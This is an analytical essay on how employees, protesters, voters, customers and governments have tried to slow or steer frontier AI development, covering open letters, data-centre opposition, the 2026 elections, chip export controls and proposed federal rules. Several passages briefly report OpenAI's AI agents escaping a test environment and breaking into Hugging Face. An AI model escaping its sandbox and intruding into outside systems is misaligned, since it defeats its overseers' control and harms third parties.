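Employees have since tried to keep companies from taking up work that a rival has refused. In 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter on military AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes reports that both companies were negotiating to take up the same arrangement. The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the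 other would give in, and that this could work only while employees didn't know where the others stood. Signing a letter falls short of refusing the work, but a refusal by staff at several companies at once would be harder to offset than the Maven protest was.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it would hire them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had agreed to return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

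This is the clearest case of staff getting what they demanded. It helped that OpenAI could not have found 700 replacements among its applicants, and that Microsoft's offer meant the employees risked little by leaving. But Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and many employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. The investors might have restored him without the letter, though the board could have refused them much more easily.

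If the board had held out, much of OpenAI's staff might well have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, so the effect on the speed of AI development was probably small. The effect on control was larger. OpenAI had set up its board so that it could overrule commercial interests, but the episode showed that the board couldn't dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. This counts against the hope that employees will restrain AI companies, because here they defeated the board that was supposed to do so.

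### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

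In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from that day. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about the statement on 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

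Unlike the Maven protesters, these employees had their managers' support. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that frontier development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the United States government.

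The companies might well have said much of this anyway. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said publicly that the industry might have to pace AI development. In early September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws also pointed to models going rogue and urged the companies to pace frontier development together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

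The signatories' most plausible contribution was common knowledge. An employee who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand colleagues at rival companies agreed, and politicians could no longer assume that only outsiders wanted a way to slow down. Careful wording helped attract so many names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for over two decades, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" because it never said that AI might wipe out humanity. A blunter text might have informed the public better but attracted fewer signatures. Since the signatories threatened nothing and addressed their request to a government, most of the statement's influence depends on what that government does.

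### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that he was leaving the industry. He argued that their safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his view, researchers who could see the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving capabilities might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

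Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he feared what the race would lead it to do later. He was therefore giving an informed opinion rather than revealing something the company had hidden.

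Losing Coxon can hardly have slowed Anthropic's research, but his post had more than 115 million views within about a day. It drew a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had signed the same statement in July. Hubinger agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He would probably not have written this that day without Coxon's post. Within days the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for slower progress, but Amodei and Altman had both raised the idea in July, so Coxon's resignation may at most have affected the timing.

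Coxon and Hubinger also show that a person's influence depends heavily on whether they leave or stay. The two evidently agreed about the danger. Coxon left and got attention that few current employees could get, but gave up any influence over the next training run. Hubinger stayed, and readers took his reply seriously partly because he still had his job.

### Whistleblower protection

Speaking out is safer than it was in 2024. That May, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in June, current and former employees of the two companies published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, because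 confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to the press or the public. California's older whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly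 when they report a suspected breach of the law.

A researcher who trains models and posts a general warning on X, as Coxon did, would probably fall outside SB 53 on both counts. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a wider range of AI workers, including contractors. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. None of these measures would replace the shares or salary that someone gives up by resigning.

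## The case for mass action by voters, protesters, workers and customers

An employee who reports a danger usually needs other people to act on the report. AI companies depend on millions of people who don't work for them. Customers pay for the models, and residents share water and electricity with the data centres that run them. Workers in other industries can bargain over how their employers use AI. Voters choose the councillors who grant building permits and the legislators who write laws. One person who withholds money, cooperation or a vote has almost no leverage, but large groups have more because a company can't replace an electorate as it can a researcher.

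Supporters of mass action also argue that a few founders, officials or experts have no right to choose AI's long-run course for everyone else. They could be right about who should steer AI even if the public can't steer it. Whether the public can depends on how often large groups manage to act together and whether they act soon enough, because withholding work gives people less leverage once machines can do it.

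### Olson's problem

People who share an interest often fail to act on it. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Helping to secure a benefit for a group leaves a member better off only if their own share of the gain is greater than what they give up to help. In a group of millions that share is tiny, and the member gets the benefit anyway if others do the work.

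A campaign may also fail, so FV has to be multiplied by how much one person's effort raises the chance of success. Suppose an AI safety law would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, and that a day of campaigning, which costs a person $150 in lost pay, raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million. The day is worth $1,000 to the public but only a thousandth of a cent to the campaigner. Now suppose the law would cost one AI company $1 billion, and that $10 million of lobbying would cut the law's chance of passing by five percentage points. The lobbying saves the company $50 million on average, so the company will pay for it.

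Olson expected small groups with large stakes to organise better than large groups with small ones. He thought large groups succeed mainly when they can reward members who help or punish those who don't, as a union does when it disciplines strikebreakers. Movements can also make taking part easier by asking for only a signature or a vote. They can organise where the harm is concentrated, since someone who lives beside a proposed data centre has much more at stake than someone who worries about AI in general. Many people also take part because they think it is right or enjoy the company, which Olson's calculation leaves out.

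Learning that many others plan to protest can make people less likely to join. In an experiment for *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told a random group of university students in Hong Kong how many of their peers planned to attend a pro-democracy march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. This was one march in an established movement, and the effect might well be the opposite in a new movement with few visible supporters.

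### What protest has changed before

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, spent part of 2023 studying whether protesters had ever helped to restrain a powerful technology. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread. Harrison thought electricity was the wrong comparison, so he looked for technologies that powerful companies or states wanted and that the public feared. He spent two to four hours on each case, then estimated how much protest, defined broadly enough to include open letters, had raised the probability of each outcome.

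| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight away from the Earth | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
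| National bans on ozone-depleting chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

Harrison originally measured the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without it. A reader pointed out that this overstates the effect, because an outcome that happened may not have been certain even with protest. If a moratorium had a 50% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, protest added 10 points, but the original formula gives 50. Harrison accepted the criticism and redefined his measure as the difference between the two probabilities. The new definition is right, but the numbers are still one person's judgement after a few hours' reading.

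Another reader objected that none of these movements had faced an industry able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers see AI as essential to national competitiveness, as earlier policymakers saw railways. Harrison replied that the money companies actually spend is what matters. German energy firms stood to gain about €73 billion from keeping their reactors open longer, and biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. He conceded that AI may be more strategically important than his other cases.

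Harrison's choice of cases is a bigger problem than his formula. He picked cases in which somebody did hold back, so we can't use his estimates to judge how often protest works. The European moratorium also affected where farmers grew genetically modified crops more than it affected the technology's progress. By his figures, Europe plants about 100,000 hectares of them and the United States more than 70 million.

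He found that trigger events, which bring many people into a movement at once, mattered in most cases. The Fukushima meltdown drew many Germans into the movement against nuclear power. A trigger event need not be a disaster or involve the technology in question. European campaigners against genetically modified crops gained from the cloning of Dolly the sheep and from mad cow disease, largely because they had been organising since the 1980s and were ready when people became alarmed. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have had a similar effect, though opposition to AI was already growing by then.

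Rainfall provides better evidence that protest itself changes votes. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people away from some of them. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with places where rain was equally likely but did not fall. Where it stayed dry, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought in more than one additional vote. Since rain is unrelated to people's opinions, the rallies must have caused at least part of the difference.

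Protesters' tactics also affect how voters respond. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans. Opponents of AI have reason to heed this finding, since in April 2026 someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026).

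### The Hollywood writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days starting in May 2023. Its members could overcome Olson's problem because the union could discipline anyone who wrote for a studio during the strike, and because studios couldn't find thousands of experienced replacements. Hollywood's actors joined the writers on strike in July.

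Under the resulting contract, AI can't count as a writer, so studios can't use machine-written text to reduce a screenwriter's credit or pay. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The union didn't win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training is unlawful.

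The screenwriters' contract won them real gains and shows that workers can bargain over AI before it replaces them. But it regulates how studios treat writers and doesn't restrict what models AI companies build. It ran only until May 2026, so the union has to defend its terms at each renewal, when AI may be a much better substitute for its members.

### Blocking data centres

Data centres give local residents some influence over AI companies, because residents can object at council meetings and vote out councillors who ignore them. In Matthews, North Carolina, a developer withdrew a project that would have funded half the city's budget after the mayor warned that it faced unanimous defeat. The mayor told Fortune (2026) that everyone who voted for it would have been out of office. Canary Media reported that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every councillor up for re-election, largely because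 the council had approved a $6 billion data centre.

The most widely used count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure as 45 projects worth $68 billion. If no project appears in both quarters, that makes at least 120 projects worth almost $200 billion in half a year. The total is about a quarter of what the big technology firms are spending on AI in 2026, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because companies spend a project's budget over several years and a delayed project may still go ahead.

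It matters whether opponents block a project or only delay it. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine in an earlier three-month period. It also notes that Data Center Watch relies on public documents such as news reports and lawsuits, and that a building boom will produce more disputes even if each community is no more hostile than before. As many as half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power limits and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside local opposition, so some of the projects that residents delayed would have been late anyway.

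On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other outlets' totals differ by a few. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Olson's theory fits the spending but not the results. Once a question is on the ballot, opposing a data centre takes a resident almost no effort, and campaign spending can't easily persuade people to want one next door.

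Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many other measures are milder. Some pause approvals for 180 days, and the most common kind in the Midwest limits a site's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have permission. According to National Law Review, approved and operating sites are becoming more valuable as new ones become harder to build. The measures may therefore strengthen companies that secured their sites early, which most supporters did not intend.

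Developers can also build elsewhere. One of the projects delayed in 2025 was a $17 billion development in the Atlanta suburbs, where the county had stopped approving data centres for 180 days. Yet by mid-2026 Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia as the busiest market for data-centre construction, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on figures from the property firm CBRE. The firm found record construction across the main American markets, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant. Some towns now act before a developer arrives. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). If enough towns do this, developers will find it harder to escape opposition by moving.

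### The Texas pause

A state can close off many more sites than a town can. Developers in Texas had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than forty times the capacity that CBRE counted in the main American markets, so developers can't seriously have expected to build most of it. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, paused grid approvals for data centres while officials audited the projects. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them (Mondaq, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

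Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Within weeks, his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the regulator began reviewing permits again, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The grid operator isn't due to report its full findings until 10 December. One early permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The halt on environmental permits lasted about two months, though Hinojosa may impose a longer one when she takes office in January.

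Public anger probably explains much of Abbott's change of course, since Republicans and Democrats across the state had been fighting projects all year. But the strained grid and requests for hundreds of gigawatts might have persuaded any governor to act. His orders dealt with electricity, water and household bills, not with what companies would train in the buildings.

### Cost and siting compared with what companies build

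The same is true of most local opposition. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a site that trains a dangerous model and one that streams films. Opponents can make AI more expensive or move it to another county without changing the direction of research.

Voters, protesters, workers and customers could slow AI down if they kept enough computing power from being built. If the computing power available to AI companies doubled every year and opposition kept it 10% below what it would otherwise have been, the companies would reach any given amount less than two months late. To delay them by a year, opponents would have to halve the total. Such a delay would help most if safety research needed less computing power than capability research, and so could continue at nearly full speed. It would help much less if companies made up the shortage by cutting safety experiments.

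Higher costs might also favour richer AI companies. They can build their own power plants, as several are doing, while smaller companies may have to rent computing capacity from competitors. People who oppose data centres because they distrust large technology companies could therefore end up with fewer, larger companies.

### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott of ChatGPT

Customers had a chance to reward one AI company and punish another in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's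 in that agreement. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to drop Claude, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. Within about a week it claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total included people who had only promised to leave or had shared news of the boycott on social media. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users the previous October, so even if all 2.5 million had left, it would have lost about 0.3% of its users. It could have lost a larger share of its revenue, because most users pay nothing and the campaign partly targeted subscribers.

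The independent data, from the research firm Sensor Tower, show that Claude's phone app overtook ChatGPT's in new American downloads for the first time that week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is good evidence that the dispute attracted people to Claude. But the app is free to download, and the figures don't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT or were still using Claude months later. Some may have been curious about an app in the news.

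Boycotts face Olson's problem in a mild form, because switching to another chatbot is easy. That ease also limits a boycott's effect on AI as a whole, because customers who move from ChatGPT to Claude still pay for frontier models. They change which company leads more than how fast the field advances. They can affect the direction of development if companies learn that customers will reward limits on military use. In this case, though, the Pentagon reached an agreement with another supplier within hours, before customers had time to respond.

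### Public opinion and the 2026 elections

Most Americans want more caution about AI. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Six in ten adults in a Pew survey said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

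The effect of these opinions on votes is less certain. In the same exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), written just before the vote, notes that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote. These findings can both be true, since a person can call many issues major when a pollster asks about each one.

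Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy, so voters were choosing between candidates with AI money on both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, drew on $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has an affiliate that raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

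| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are a poor measure of leverage. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but his defeat mobilised Leading the Future's opponents. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

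Money was less effective once the contest reached the wider public. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won in places where their party usually struggles. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated a Republican senator he had called "the face of data centers". *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes similar campaigns in Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats nearly everywhere, so many of these candidates might have won on other issues. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

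The results may still influence politicians, because they act on why they think their colleagues lost their seats. Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation although Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House of Representatives. Turning public concern into federal law is harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to advance, so opponents of a popular AI law need to persuade only 41 senators to block it.

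## The case for government regulation

Supporters of a federal AI law think it is worth seeking the 60 Senate votes it would need, because governments have powers that employees, protesters and customers lack. A state can bind every company in its territory, including those that would never volunteer. It can also compel disclosure, block the release of a model, stop chips leaving the country and make treaties. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public even if all the others behave perfectly, and that only a legal mandate can make every company comply (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

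One argument for government regulation is that a law can slow every AI company in a country at once, so competitors there can't offset one company's restraint by pulling ahead.

### How each instrument acts on development

Disclosure laws influence companies indirectly. When a company must publish its safety plan and report accidents, critics have something to check, and the company may take more care because outsiders will see the results. These laws can also make a company's own promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for ignoring the safety framework it published, even though the state didn't write the framework.

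Testing before release can change what a company builds if failing the test has consequences. If officials can block a model, they must show that it is too dangerous, whereas licensing requires the company to show that its model is safe enough before going ahead. Either rule can fail to cover the most important moment if it applies only to products, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

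The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a round of testing would cost a company $500 million in lost profit. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which wouldn't deter a company that cared only about money even if it were certain to pay. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, which would be enough to deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about 42%.

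Because so few firms make the best chips, a government that controls their exports can limit how much computing power another country gets. This slows foreign developers directly. It improves safety at home only if domestic companies use their longer lead to take more care, which export controls don't require.

Governments can also steer AI with money, by funding safety research that companies have little commercial reason to do and by buying only from suppliers that meet certain standards. But a large buyer can instead push suppliers to be less cautious, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

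Agreements between states are the only legal means of binding companies in more than one country. A government that signs one needs some way of knowing whether the other side is keeping to it. Amodei himself warns that authoritarian governments might secretly break such agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

### What is in force, and what has changed

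The European Union has the widest powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, fining developers and ordering them to withdraw models from the European market. It doesn't appear to have publicly imposed a fine or ordered a withdrawal in the first four months, though that is little time for a contested case.

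Most large developers signed a voluntary code in 2025 that sets out how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The signatures are weak evidence that developers changed their conduct, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already testing their models for biological and cyber risks.

In the United States, the binding rules come from states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed a third transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic supported all three, as Amodei recounts in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

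Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy of its own. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one text for the law and another "for real" when they need to. SB 53 made it illegal for companies to break the promises in their frameworks, and enforcement could give those promises more force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI denied it and said the wording had been ambiguous.

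The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee but has no legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's), so the Accord can't have caused those promises. Any effect would show at the companies that had promised less. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, also confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency is investigating the industry. The FTC can demand internal records, but an inquiry alone doesn't require a company to build anything differently.

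In the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking about the most advanced systems. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, but it does not limit what either country trains.

Two other cases are better evidence of changed conduct. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used an existing privacy law to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it within a month, after adding an age check and a form that let people refuse the use of their personal data in training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to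 Congress about sales to China. Both companies acted quickly because a government could cut off something they wanted. Neither case slowed the development of frontier models, and it is hard to find a law aimed at AI that has, except possibly the controls on chips.

### Whether chip controls slowed China

The United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later to cover those too.

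Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that American controls on chip exports hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than its leading American rivals because it had been trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These developers had some reason to blame the controls, since doing so made their results look more impressive and gave Washington a reason to relax the rules, but the weakness DeepSeek admitted in its technical report is harder to dismiss than complaints made in interviews.

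DeepSeek's V3 shows what a skilled team could do under the weaker first version of the export controls, though people who think the controls failed often cite it. The model came close to the best American models in December 2024, after a final training run that cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, one of the slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could sell there until October 2023. V3 also suggests that scarcity may have encouraged Chinese engineers to become more efficient, which would offset part of the controls' effect.

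The controls have also had gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole.

The government has loosened the rules too. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each chip counted as one H100, together they would provide about half the computing capacity OpenAI was estimated to have at the end of 2025. None of these chips had shipped by May, and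 Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Members of both parties now want the annual defence bill to restrict chip sales, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users.

The evidence suggests that chip controls slowed Chinese developers somewhat, mainly by limiting how large a model they could train and how many customers they could serve while still doing research. The effect is hard to isolate because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips, and Chinese developers would probably have had less capital than American ones anyway. Even with the controls, Chinese developers have followed closely, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

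### Forecasts of what safeguards could prevent

Estimates of how much harm mandatory safeguards would prevent are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute published one in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

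The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this to take until after 2030, but a test that the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that a model had already reached that level by April 2025. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies both protected their models against misuse and kept the most capable ones proprietary, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and customers.

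On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The forecasts are opinions about events with almost no precedent, and experts who misjudged the timing by years could be just as wrong about the safeguards. Still, the result supports regulation in one respect, because the safeguards need to cover everyone. A single careless DNA supplier, or a single company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, could undo much of the benefit. A national law can't cover suppliers and developers abroad.

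### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's proposal

Amodei has become more willing to ask for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2025 because nobody knew enough about the risks to legislate well. By June 2026 he wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and sets out five principles for a federal law.

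The first principle would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to report any serious incident. Under the second, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use, but only through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. The third would require every frontier company to let evaluators work inside it.

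The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a company produced a better model every 120 days, then without a limit each model could help build its successor for all 120 days. With a 90-day wait, it could help for only the last 30, and the older model would do the work until then. If new models appeared every 60 days, the same wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as development speeds up. Anthropic already makes itself wait, but for only 14 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company might agree to wait if its rivals had to do the same.

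The fifth principle is pacing across the whole industry. Officials could stop companies from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let an agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. Without values, it is impossible to say how much the rule would slow companies down.

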